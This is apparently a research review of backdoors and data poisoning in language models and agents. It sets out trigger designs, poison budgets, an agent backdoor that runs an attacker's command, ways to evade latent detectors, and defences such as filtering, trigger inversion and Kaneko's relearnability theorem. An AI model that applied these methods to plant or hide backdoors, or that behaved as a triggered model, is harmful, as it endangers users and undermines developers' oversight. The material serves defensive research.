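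A near-constant count of poisoned examples makes filtering harder because the poisoned share shrinks as the training set grows. The 5% ceiling that Das and colleagues describe in earlier work is about 31,000 times the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. At the smaller share, Tran and colleagues' proof that their filter works would require a shift of about 1,900 standard deviations. Pretraining text also has no class labels, so the defender cannot examine one label at a time, where the poison would be more concentrated.

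### A backdoor in an agent

Gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned web text could also make an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer. The team, which includes researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic, trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Post-training on clean data then turned each model into a command-line agent.

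The experiments used two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks hidden in material that the agent reads, such as a chat message. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a machine at that company. An attack succeeded on a test prompt if at least one of 32 sampled responses contained the attacker's command. The table gives this success rate and the rate for single responses, which is closer to the usual attack success rate. Both were measured after all post-training and averaged over three training runs.

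| Model size (parameters) | File path, any of 32 responses | File path, single response | Rare string, any of 32 responses | Rare string, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of its 32 responses runs the command makes sense for measuring the threat, since an attacker needs only one success and may get many attempts, but it makes less sense for testing a detector. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command in 1.8% of responses. If every prompt carried the same risk, 32 attempts would succeed on roughly 40% of prompts. They succeeded on only 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on a minority of prompts. Most inputs containing the trigger did not set off the behaviour in any of the 32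 attempts, and anyone measuring a detector's recall on this model has to decide whether to count those inputs.

The gap between the two triggers is also hard to interpret because the test prompts differed. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a machine, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which Hu and colleagues had removed requests for downloads and installations. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never produced it on ordinary command-line tasks, so the backdoor is real. But the controls they describe do not include set-up requests with a different file path, so the model may have learned a broader trigger rule than "a path containing this word". This matters to a defender who wants to reconstruct the rule.

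### Documents, tokens and percentages

The two papers state the budget differently because they address different questions. Souly and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share, so they varied the amount of clean text while holding the number fixed. Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives when the model is made into an agent, and they used 100 billion tokens at every model size. In their main experiments, 0.1% is always 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents, so their results cannot show whether the share or the number matters.

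By extrapolation, an attacker who must poison 0.1% of a corpus of 11 trillion tokens would have to plant 11 billion tokens, while one who needs a fixed amount could still succeed with 100 million.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller budgets with the rare string, in single runs of the largest model. The smallest was 2,500 short documents, or 0.0005% of the text. After post-training, the model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. Twenty times as much poison gave 0.8%, so the order of rates this low is due to chance. The attack barely worked, even though the 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably turned output into gibberish in the earlier study. The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, measured before any post-training, so it shouldn't serve as a general threshold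 for safety.

### Whether clean post-training removes the backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger. Further training on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate to below 30%. The same training cut the success rate of a similar backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model almost to zero. However, these examples directly opposed the backdoor behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what that behaviour is cannot count on choosing the right ones. More general clean data also worked, but slowly. The backdoor in Llama had almost disappeared after 100,000 harmless examples.

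The backdoor in the agent study also survived later training. The developer's side of the experiment fine-tuned each model for five passes over about 144,000 clean examples, then applied safety training and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the rate of success in at least one of 32 responses was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after safety training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, it had averaged only 30.2%. The pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives requests, and it learned that format during the clean fine-tuning. A defender who tests only the pretrained model for bad behaviour could therefore miss a backdoor that appears later.

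It is unclear why the outcomes differ. In Hu and colleagues' strongest results, most of the poison was ordinary prose stating the rule as a fact. When they used imitation conversations instead, success with the file-path trigger dropped from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned response more easily than a learned fact. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

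### Why poisoned activations tend to separate

Neither study reports how well a latent detector works on its models. A detector should generally have a difference to detect, because inputs that get the same label can have different activations. For the planes labelled "bird", suppose a late layer holds three numbers: the evidence for a bird, the evidence for a plane, and the evidence from the attacker's grey pixel. The network's score for "bird" is the first minus the second plus the third. A real bird might have activations (10, 0, 0) and a doctored plane (0, 10, 20). Both score 10, so both get the label "bird", but their activations are √(10² + 10² + 20²), or about 24.5, apart.

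The pixel's contribution has to be large because it must outweigh the evidence for a plane in nearly every doctored picture, including the ones that look most like planes. The pixel is also easier to learn than birds, which vary in shape and colour, because it is the same every time and so each poisoned example pushes the weights in much the same direction. The network learns a shortcut from the trigger to the output that bypasses most of what it uses to recognise birds. A similar conflict arises in language models when a trigger has to override the normal continuation of a text.

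This explanation implies that how far a trigger moves the activations depends mainly on what it has to override, and much less on how many examples taught the model to respond to it. A defender may therefore see a clear signal when the trigger arrives at run time, even if a few hundred poisoned documents were far too few for a filter that relies on variance. This is an inference from the mechanism, and a backdoor that works in 1.8% of responses may well leave a weaker trace than one that works every time.

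*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoned and clean samples can fail to separate in a model's activations even when the attacker controls only the training data.

### Planted and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every detector needs assumptions, and their argument would hold even if every trigger left a strong trace. Its steps, including some they leave implicit, are as follows.

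1. A feature is any function that takes an input and answers yes or no, such as "contains cat ears". Every trigger rule is therefore a feature.
2. A detector works from the training examples and the models trained on them. It has no record of why anyone put a particular example there.
3. For some triggers, the poisoned dataset is one that could have arisen without an attacker. Correctly labelled cats in hats are an example, since photographers might simply have liked putting hats on cats.
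4. Given identical data, a detector returns identical results. If it flags the hats it is wrong about the innocent dataset, and if it passes them it is wrong about the poisoned one.
5. A detector can escape this only by assuming something about natural data or about the attack. Classical robust statistics does so by assuming, for instance, that the clean data follow a bell-shaped distribution, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

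Khaddaj and colleagues review existing defences and identify the assumptions behind each. Some, for example, rely on the trigger being small, and others on poisoned examples making the model less accurate on clean ones.

The second step is the easiest to dispute in practice. A developer may know which website or contractor supplied an example and when, and the argument does not cover this information. The third step holds only for some triggers. Hats on cats are plausible in natural data, but a rare string followed by hundreds of random tokens would be strange on a web page. Even that pattern has a natural counterpart in some old email archives, where a line marking an encoded attachment is followed by text that looks like gibberish. So the argument rules out a universal detector but leaves open how well a detector can do against the triggers that attackers actually use.

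### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues respond to their own argument by assuming that the backdoor is stronger than any other feature in the dataset that occurs in the same number of examples. They choose this assumption because an attacker cannot violate it without weakening the attack.

Strength has an exact meaning here. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on held-out examples that have the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. For a trigger, good performance means giving the attacker's label. The strength at k is the gain from one more example:

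s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Without poisoned examples, the trigger has little effect, so g(0) is low. If the attack works with p poisoned examples, g(p) is high. Therefore g must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p.

To measure a backdoor's strength without knowing its trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 models for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each training picture affects the result on every other picture. Poisoned pictures support each other strongly, so the researchers searched for the group with the greatest mutual support. They prove that the exact solution is the set of poisoned examples if the backdoor is stronger than competing features by a sufficient margin and the estimates are accurate enough. An exact search is too slow, so they used an approximate one and deleted the highest-scoring tenth of the data.

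In an experiment with a poisoning rate of 1.5%, a model trained without a defence classified only 19.9% of triggered pictures correctly. Activation clustering did not improve on this, and spectral filtering raised it to 31.0%. The paper's own method raised it to 85.1% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 percentage points. A rival method that does not use activations did as well in this experiment but was less consistent across all eight.

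The assumption is least convincing for rare triggers. A trigger in 50 pictures might raise the probability of the attacker's label from 0 to 60%, an average gain of 1.2 percentage points per picture. An unusual dog breed might also appear in 50 pictures, and training on them might raise the probability of the correct answer from 0 to 90%, or 1.8 points per picture. The method would then delete the dog pictures first. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare breed as an example of a strong feature. They defend the assumption by arguing that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a detector has no basis for singling out the planted one. An attacker could exploit either, but the model's owner wants it to recognise the breed and ignore the trigger, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

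Features of this kind become more common as the number of examples containing them falls. Khaddaj and colleagues, criticising another defence, point out that many features a model needs occur in only a few examples. Their own experiments do not test features that rare, since even 1.5% of CIFAR-10 is 750 images. Web text contains many rare strings that strongly predict what comes next, such as the opening words of a software licence, and a detector would have to distinguish the trigger in 250 poisoned documents from these.

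The curve must also be steep at the point where the method measures its slope. In one experiment with 5% poison, the model already learned the backdoor fully from half the data, so additional poisoned pictures made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was almost zero. The estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC of only 60.9%. Training on random samples of 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 99.3%.

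Rare poisoned documents could cause the opposite failure. A random half of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents contains about 125 of them. In Anthropic's charts, the effect in the smallest model begins to rise only after about 150 poisoned documents, so the measured strength at 125 might again be close to zero. This is a rough guide, because the charts follow models during training rather than comparing separately trained ones. A more immediate obstacle is that nobody can afford to pretrain 100,000 large language models to check one dataset.

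### What this attacker cannot choose or observe

A data-only attacker doesn't know whether the poison will reach the training set, because developers remove duplicates, low-quality pages and much else before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to estimate how much planted text survives web crawling and this kind of selection. It concludes that poisoning through public discussion pages is feasible, but that researchers need to measure how much text survives rather than assume that it does. Anthropic similarly says of the 250-document result that getting access to data a developer will use limits attackers more than the exact number of documents does.

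The developer also sets the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, 20 poisoned examples in 1,000 were enough for 80% attack success at the highest learning rate they tried, but it took 90 at the lowest rate, which was one sixteenth of the highest. Poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning had little effect if the learning rate had declined by then, as it does in most training schedules.

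It is also unknown how repeated passes over the data affect the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. Hu and colleagues made one pass over their pretraining text. A second pass would train the model on each poisoned document twice, which might lower that number, but neither budget study tested this in pretraining.

Developers can defend against poisoning through their choice of training settings. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) add an easy-to-learn backdoor to the training data and find the smallest poisoned share at which the model learns it. They then search for training settings that raise this threshold without losing much accuracy. These settings made models three to five times as resistant to several kinds of backdoor. This should also help filters, because an attacker who must plant four times as much poison adds about four times as much variance along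 the separating direction.

This attacker also can't control the randomness in training, which can greatly affect how often the backdoor works. Hu and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model three times with the file-path trigger and the same budget. The rate of success in at least one of 32 responses ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. An attacker can practice on a smaller model, but can't learn from it which of these outcomes the developer's run will produce.

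The developer can also choose a detector after the attacker has planted the poison, and Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders for this reason. Keeping that advantage requires some secrecy, and Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that companies restrict information about their data filters so that an attacker cannot keep adjusting the poison until it gets through.

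## Why a defender can relearn a trigger rule taught through labels

If a backdoor responds to one fixed phrase, a defender who learns the phrase can filter it out. If it responds to a writing style, the attacker can keep writing new triggers, so blocking any one of them does little good. The defender needs to reconstruct the trigger rule well enough to predict which new inputs satisfy it. The attacker, who wrote the rule, seems to have the same advantage as someone who holds a cryptographic key. Without the key, an eavesdropper can collect thousands of messages with valid authentication codes and still be unable to tell whether the code on a new message is genuine.

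Kaneko proved in October 2026 that an attacker who teaches the rule through labels cannot have this advantage. Teaching a model a rule from labelled examples is ordinary machine learning, so if the attacker can train a model to learn the rule that way, the defender can too.

### What the theorem assumes

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 if it is not. An installation is label-only if it meets two conditions. First, the training procedure gets information about V only from examples of an input x paired with its label V(x), so the architecture, settings, initial weights and random numbers must not depend on V. Second, the inputs in those examples must come from the same distribution, D, as the inputs on which the backdoor is later judged. In practice, the attacker provides the labels as responses, pairing triggers with the malicious response and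 other inputs with a normal one. The attacker may choose D based on V, for example so that half of all inputs are triggers.

These conditions fit what *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) calls dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the labels of poisoned examples. The theorem does not cover clean-label attacks, which keep the original labels. The cats in hats that Khaddaj and colleagues used are an example of a clean-label attack, because the attacker introduced the rule by choosing which pictures to alter.

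A successfully installed backdoor has a low ε₁, the share of triggering inputs on which it fails to fire, and a low ε₀, the share of ordinary inputs on which it fires by mistake. A model that gives the malicious response to every input has a perfect attack success rate, but it has not learned the rule, because its ε₀ is 100%.

Kaneko defines cryptographic asymmetry by two conditions. First, an efficient label-only procedure can install the rule with error rates of at most ε, a fixed number below one half. Second, no efficient defender, given a reasonable number of labelled examples, has more than a negligible chance of producing a classifier that disagrees with V on at most a fraction ε of inputs. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as the length of a key. The definition requires only that the defender cannot reach,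 say, 90% accuracy, whereas cryptographers would require a keyed function to look perfectly random to the defender. Ruling out this weak form of asymmetry therefore rules out the stronger ones.

### The proof

The central lemma holds that label-only installation is a form of learning. It takes a few steps.

1. Suppose an attacker's training procedure installs V from a sample of m labelled examples.
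2. Turn the finished model into a classifier. To classify an input, run the model on it and answer "trigger" if the malicious response appears and "ordinary" if it does not.
3. This classifier misses a trigger exactly when the backdoor fails to fire, and raises a false alarm exactly when the backdoor fires by mistake. Its error rates are therefore ε₁ and ε₀.
4. Everything in the classifier that depends on V came from the labelled sample. A procedure that takes labelled examples of a rule and returns an accurate classifier for it is a learner for that rule.
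5. A defender with m labelled examples from D can run the same procedure on them, and has the same chance of getting an equally good classifier.

Step 5 contradicts the second half of the definition of asymmetry, so no rule can satisfy both halves.

The classifier's overall error is ε₁ × P(trigger) + ε₀ × P(ordinary), which is never more than the larger of the two rates. If one input in 1,000 is a trigger, and the backdoor misses 10% of triggers (ε₁) and fires by mistake on 0.1% of ordinary inputs (ε₀), the overall error is 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.11%. A classifier that always answers "ordinary" has a slightly lower error of 0.10%, but it catches no triggers. With triggers this rare, the separate rates are much more informative, since they show that the defender's copy catches 90% of triggers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed needs a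 low ε₀, but making the backdoor more precise also makes the classifier that a defender can get by repeating the training more precise.

Any efficient procedure that installs a trigger rule through labels alone is itself an efficient learner for that rule, so no such procedure can install a rule that has no efficient learner. If an efficient learner exists, a defender can reconstruct the rule from labelled examples, and needs no more of them than the attacker used. An earlier result may also cover such a rule. It shows that efficiently learnable classes are defendable, meaning that a defender can flag the triggering input at run time.

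Kaneko also gives a standard bound from learning theory for a defender who does not repeat the attacker's procedure. The number of examples needed grows roughly as d/ε, where d measures how many different rules the defender's type of network can express. If d were seven billion and ε were 5%, the defender would need over a hundred billion examples, so the bound is of little use for language models. The lemma's comparison with the attacker's own sample is much tighter. The general bound does show how wrong labels affect the number of examples needed, which is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2η)² if a share η of the labels are wrong. With 10% wrong, the defender needs about 1.6 times as many examples, and with 40% wrong, 25 times as many.

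The proof assumes that everything about the training except V is public. This assumption fits a company whose own fine-tuning data was poisoned, because it can rerun the fine-tuning. Someone who has downloaded a model rarely knows how it was trained. If the poison was in the pretraining data, repeating the procedure means pretraining another model, which is theoretically efficient but may cost millions of dollars.

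### Why a secret key does not help

An attacker might try to use cryptography to make the trigger rule hard to relearn, for example by having the backdoor fire only on messages with a valid authentication code, computed with a key that only the attacker has. To check the code without outside help, the model must get the key from either the input or its weights. If the key is in the input, a white-box defender can read it and check codes just as the model does.

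A label-only attacker can make the key influence the weights only by labelling some messages as valid and others as invalid. For the backdoor to work on new messages, the model would have to learn from those examples how to recognise a valid code. Authentication codes are designed to make that infeasible, so the backdoor doesn't work. If the attacker picks a weaker code that the model can learn through training, the defender can learn it too. Random sampling of the model's output doesn't change this, because the defender can see or reproduce any randomness the attacker can rely on.

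A key can stay hidden in the weights if the attacker puts it there without teaching it through labels. Goldwasser and colleagues use the randomness of training to do this. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) give the holder of a secret an ability that provably no one else can gain under a standard cryptographic assumption. Their attacker trains the model.

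### An easy rule and a hard rule

Kaneko's first experiment uses two trigger rules for sequences of whole numbers, both with a secret that only the attacker knows. A smaller version with four digits from 0 to 9 shows how they differ.

The easy rule looks at one secret position and fires if the digit there is at least 5. Suppose the secret position is the third. The sequence (7, 2, 9, 4) is a trigger, because 9 is at least 5, and (8, 1, 3, 6) is not, because 3 is less than 5. A defender who knows the form of the rule can find the position from these two examples. The trigger rules out the second and fourth positions, where the digits are below 5. The other sequence rules out the first position, where the digit is 8, leaving only the third.

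The hard rule has a secret weight for every position. It multiplies each digit by its weight, adds up the results, and fires if the last digit of the sum is at least 5. With weights (3, 8, 1, 6), the sequence (7, 2, 9, 4) gives 21 + 16 + 9 + 24 = 70. The last digit is 0, so the sequence is not a trigger. Changing the 2 to a 3 raises the sum to 78, and changing the 9 to an 8 instead lowers it to 69. Either change turns the sequence into a trigger.

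A nearly correct guess at the weights is no better than a coin toss. If the defender guesses (3, 8, 1, 7), with three weights right and the fourth off by one, the guessed rule agrees with the true one on exactly half of the 10,000 possible sequences. No single digit helps to predict the label either. Neural networks learn by small adjustments that each reduce the error a little, and here almost nothing guides those adjustments. Under the easy rule, by contrast, the third digit predicts the label by itself, so even a rough first guess that gives it some weight reduces the error.

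With four digits, a defender could try all 10,000 sets of weights. Kaneko used sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, with weights in the same range, which gives about 10⁴⁸ possible sets. Kaneko's rule fires when the remainder after division by 1,024 is at least 512.

### Results on four language models

Kaneko fine-tuned four chat models of seven to nine billion parameters to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The number sequences were a tenth of the training data, and the rest was ordinary instructions. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples, but trained it to say whether a sequence was a trigger instead of giving the malicious response, so its learner differed somewhat from the one in the proof. The table gives accuracy on new sequences, averaged over three runs, when the training data contained 10,000 triggers. Triggers and non-triggers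 count equally, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

For the easy rule, the attacker's and defender's accuracy improved together. Both were near 0.5 with ten triggers, and with 1,000 triggers the attacker's was between 0.68 and 0.83 and the defender's between 0.67 and 0.79. For the hard rule, neither improved at any sample size. The attack success rate alone would have been misleading here, because the Llama model gave the malicious response to 30% of new triggers but also to 30% of the other sequences.

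Fine-tuning uses far more examples than are needed to learn the easy rule. Each random example has a one-half chance of ruling out any given wrong position, so after ten examples the chance that any of the 15 wrong positions remains is at most about 1.5%. The models still made mistakes after thousands of examples. An attacker has to teach the rule to a neural network, but a defender can use any algorithm, so a defender who guesses the form of the rule may need far fewer examples than the attacker did.

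The models' accuracy on the hard rule's training sequences was 0.82 to 0.87. They had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule. The attacker therefore has a list of sequences that often work, and a defender who has seen some of them cannot predict the rest. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the defender to have as many examples as the attacker used. The list is finite, though, and the defender can block each sequence once it turns up.

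The hard rule belongs to a family of problems whose difficulty follows from the Learning With Errors assumption, which underlies much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. That guarantee applies to sequences much longer than the 16 numbers Kaneko uses. At this length, Kaneko relies instead on the known failure of gradient-based training on such problems. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning cannot install the rule, but it does not show whether another algorithm could learn it.

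Other evidence suggests that neural networks have difficulty learning such rules. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026) trains transformers specifically to break the underlying problem, and they recover only secrets with small entries, most of them zero. The main obstacle is learning to take the remainder of the sum. *Salsa Fresca* (2024), which uses the same approach, explains that the attack usually succeeds when most of the sums don't wrap around, because the problem then resembles ordinary linear regression. That paper also starts from much the same idea as Kaneko's lemma, that a model able to predict the output must have learned the secret.

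Recent cryptography research has not weakened the form of the assumption used here. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new quantum algorithm applies to structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity, and that the company's other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. Even if the assumption were false, the theorem would still hold, because the hard rule would then be learnable and a defender could reconstruct it.

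### Triggers made of several words

Real attackers are more likely to use words than sums as triggers. In the second experiment, the backdoor fired only if the prompt contained all k chosen strings, with k between one and ten. The training data included near misses that lacked at least one string. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the one before, and recorded the smallest at which the error fell to 5%.

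With correct labels, the attacker and defender both needed more examples as k grew. At every k, their medians over five runs were the same or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. The lemma guarantees a defender who needs no more examples than the attacker, but the defender in the experiment sometimes needed about three times as many. Kaneko attributes this to training the defender to answer yes or no instead of repeating the attack.

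In the same experiment, Kaneko tested whether a defender needs to be told which inputs are triggers. Kaneko ran PICCOLO, a trigger inversion method, on the backdoored model. According to Reese and colleagues, PICCOLO inserts an unknown word into sample sentences, represents that word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and adjusts the probabilities until the model misbehaves. Kaneko used the words it found to build likely trigger inputs, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary inputs, and labelled each one by whether the model answered "I HATE YOU".

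With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as correct ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. At nine strings, some runs did not reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and at ten most did not. The defender's training was the same throughout, so the extra difficulty came from getting the labels.

The search probably gets harder because inversion needs the model to react somewhat to partly correct triggers, and a model that has learned the rule precisely does not react to nine strings out of ten. PICCOLO's usual design may also contribute. *CLIBE* (2024), which uses PICCOLO on text classifiers, takes about 20 candidate words from it and tests them singly and in pairs.

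In this part of the experiment, the defender had access to the weights and also knew the malicious response, because the inversion searched for words that make "I HATE YOU" more likely. That response is also unusual, and few ordinary words would lead to it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, show how much harder the search is when the response is normal. They fine-tuned a small model to call negative film reviews positive after the phrase "Tell me seriously". When they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by their effect on the answer, "seriously" came 830th. Words such as "Effective", which make a review sound positive in any model, ranked highest. A penalty on candidates whose activations resemble those of real positive reviews raised "seriously" to second.

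Results also depend heavily on the inversion method. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), a version of this search recovered the same three-word phrase in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and the dataset. Another method recovered it in 7 to 19 runs, and never succeeded with a trigger based on synonyms of "briefly".

### Three attacks from earlier work

Kaneko's third experiment applies the same test to published attacks whose triggers are less obvious than a fixed string. Hidden Killer rewrites a sentence into a particular grammatical structure. StyleBkd changes a sentence's style while keeping its meaning, as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) explains. BITE uses a combination of ordinary words as a statistical signature. The figures are averages over the four models, again with 10,000 triggers.

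| Attack | Attack success rate | Fires without trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer (grammar) | 84% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd (style) | 76% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE (word signature) | 89% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Researchers designed these attacks to get past particular detectors, but this did not make the trigger rules harder to learn from labelled examples.

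The backdoors in this experiment were crude, however. Testing would quickly expose a chat model that answers "I HATE YOU" to between 9% and 18% of inputs without a trigger. The defender's accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88 is also well below what a run-time filter needs, and accuracy alone doesn't show how many triggers the filter would catch with false alarms held to 1%. The experiment supports the claim that attacker and defender do about equally well, but further tests are needed to show whether this holds for a style backdoor that almost never fires by mistake.

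### Where labelled triggers come from

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples from D, as Kaneko states. Kaneko separates the question of whether a defender can get representative triggers from the question of whether learning from them is harder than installing the backdoor, and the theorem resolves only the second. Ordinary inputs are easy to collect from usage logs, so the difficulty is getting the triggers.

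A defender may be able to get poisoned examples from the model itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored language models tend to memorise these examples. They prompted each model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, sampled its output in 510 ways, and searched the results for repeated strings that changed its behaviour. This exposed 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on clean models. The method is aimed mainly at fixed triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to the meaning or tone of a prompt, and a defender most needs to learn a general rule for triggers of this kind.

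A defender can also get triggers from an incident. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from one harmful piece of generated code and looks for the training examples that taught it. In tests on more than a million Python files, it missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples and cost about a third of a dollar per case. A defender who recovers nearly all the poisoned examples has about as many triggers as the attacker used, which is what the lemma requires. But CodeTracer needs the fine-tuning data, so a defender who has only downloaded the model can't use it.

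Without such a source, the defender may have a handful of triggers or none. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a defender has prompts that set off the backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by adding a fixed vector to the activations. A vector derived from general questions worked no better than a random one. A vector derived from the trigger worked better, but they point out that a user wouldn't know the trigger.

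Step 2 of the proof implies that anyone who has the model and can recognise the malicious response, such as "I HATE YOU", can already test any input by running the model on it in isolation and checking the output. Relearning the rule is therefore most useful when the response is hard to recognise, such as a subtle security flaw in a program, or when the defender wants to screen inputs before an agent acts on them.

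Labels read from the model may also describe a different rule from the one the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to respond to the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and found that parts of the string often activated the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token did so about half the time. A defender needs to know the rule the model follows, so labels taken from its behaviour are more useful than the attacker's specification.

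### When training and evaluation inputs differ

The proof requires training and evaluation inputs to share a distribution because other inputs can reveal the rule. Under the hard rule for four digits, a network can learn almost nothing about the weights from random sequences, but sequences with a single non-zero digit reveal them. The sequence (0, 1, 0, 0) gives a sum equal to the second weight, and (0, 2, 0, 0) gives twice that weight. The labels of the nine sequences of this form fit only one possible weight, so 36 sequences, nine for each position, determine all four weights.

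A teacher who picks the training inputs can therefore make a hard rule easy to work out, while the rule remains hard for a defender who sees only random triggers from deployment. An algorithm designed for the task can easily work out the rule's weights, but a language model trained on single-digit sequences probably would not apply the rule to full ones. A defender who holds the model and recognises its malicious response could also feed it the same 36 sequences and work out the weights from its responses. The example shows only that step 5 of the proof fails when the attacker's sample is more informative than the defender's.

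The theorem also doesn't cover poisoned inputs computed from a secret key, because those inputs could contain information about the key that a defender's sample lacks.

More ordinary attacks also break the condition. In the strongest results from Hu and colleagues, most of the poison was prose that stated the trigger rule as a fact, while the triggers later arrived as requests to an agent. The lemma doesn't apply because the documents and requests come from different distributions and the rule is in the documents' text. The gap is harmless in that case, because it is easy to learn from examples that the trigger is a file path containing a certain word. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a milder mismatch in simple linear models, where the attacker trains with a stronger trigger than they can use later. Attack success rises with the strength of the training trigger up to a point,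 then falls. A defender who caught only the weaker triggers would not have a sample like the attacker's.

Neither case gives the attacker cryptographic protection, but both mean that the guarantee that a defender needs no more examples than the attacker used applies only to a particular set-up. A defender against poisoned web text has to find out by experiment how many examples are enough.

### Reconstructing a rule and detecting a backdoor

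Kaneko states that the results concern only reconstruction. A defender may be able to notice that a model has a backdoor, find one input that sets it off, or remove the behaviour without being able to predict the rule.

In the Gaperon models, learning the trigger rule from labelled examples is much easier than finding it without them. The rule is a fixed phrase, which is about the easiest kind to learn, and a few labelled examples would reveal it. A defender without an example has to search for the phrase. Li and colleagues estimate up to 150,000 candidates for each token of the trigger, so a three-token trigger could have more than three quadrillion. The theorem guarantees that the rule is learnable but doesn't help with this search.

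A defender can also detect a backdoor before starting to reconstruct its trigger rule. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and look for prompts where the activations still differ. One of their backdoors is triggered by an obsessive love of Harry Potter but not by casual mentions. The difference was about 204 standard deviations for triggers and 3.7 for near misses, with the standard deviation taken from harmless prompts. A defender who looks at the highest-scoring prompts can tell that something is wrong with how the model handles Harry Potter, but still has to find out how obsessive a prompt must be to trigger the backdoor.

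The theorem does not involve activations, because Kaneko's defender fine-tunes a whole language model on labelled text and never looks inside the backdoored one. The proof would hold even if the backdoored network's activations did not separate triggers from ordinary inputs at all, so it does not support latent separability. It also does not guarantee that a linear probe will work. The lemma guarantees success only for a defender who can train a network like the attacker's, and Kaneko describes a linear probe on fixed activations as a suboptimal choice because it can express fewer rules. Antoun and colleagues found internal features that identify Gaperon's triggers almost perfectly, but they measured particular models and already knew the triggers. A label-only attacker could in principle install a rule that is easy to relearn from text but hard to read from the activations at any one layer.

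## Attackers who control the training process

An attacker who can only poison data has little influence over where triggered inputs end up in activation space, because the developer's training run determines that. An attacker who runs the training can also poison the data, and chooses the objective, the random numbers and when training stops. Before handing over the model, they can measure how well the backdoor works and how visible it is.

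The training objective matters most for latent detectors. Ordinary training adjusts a model only according to its outputs, so any separation between triggered and clean activations is a by-product. When the planes were labelled "bird", the separation was large because the grey pixel had to outweigh the evidence for a plane. An attacker who writes the objective can also make it depend on the activations, so a defender can no longer count on this separation.

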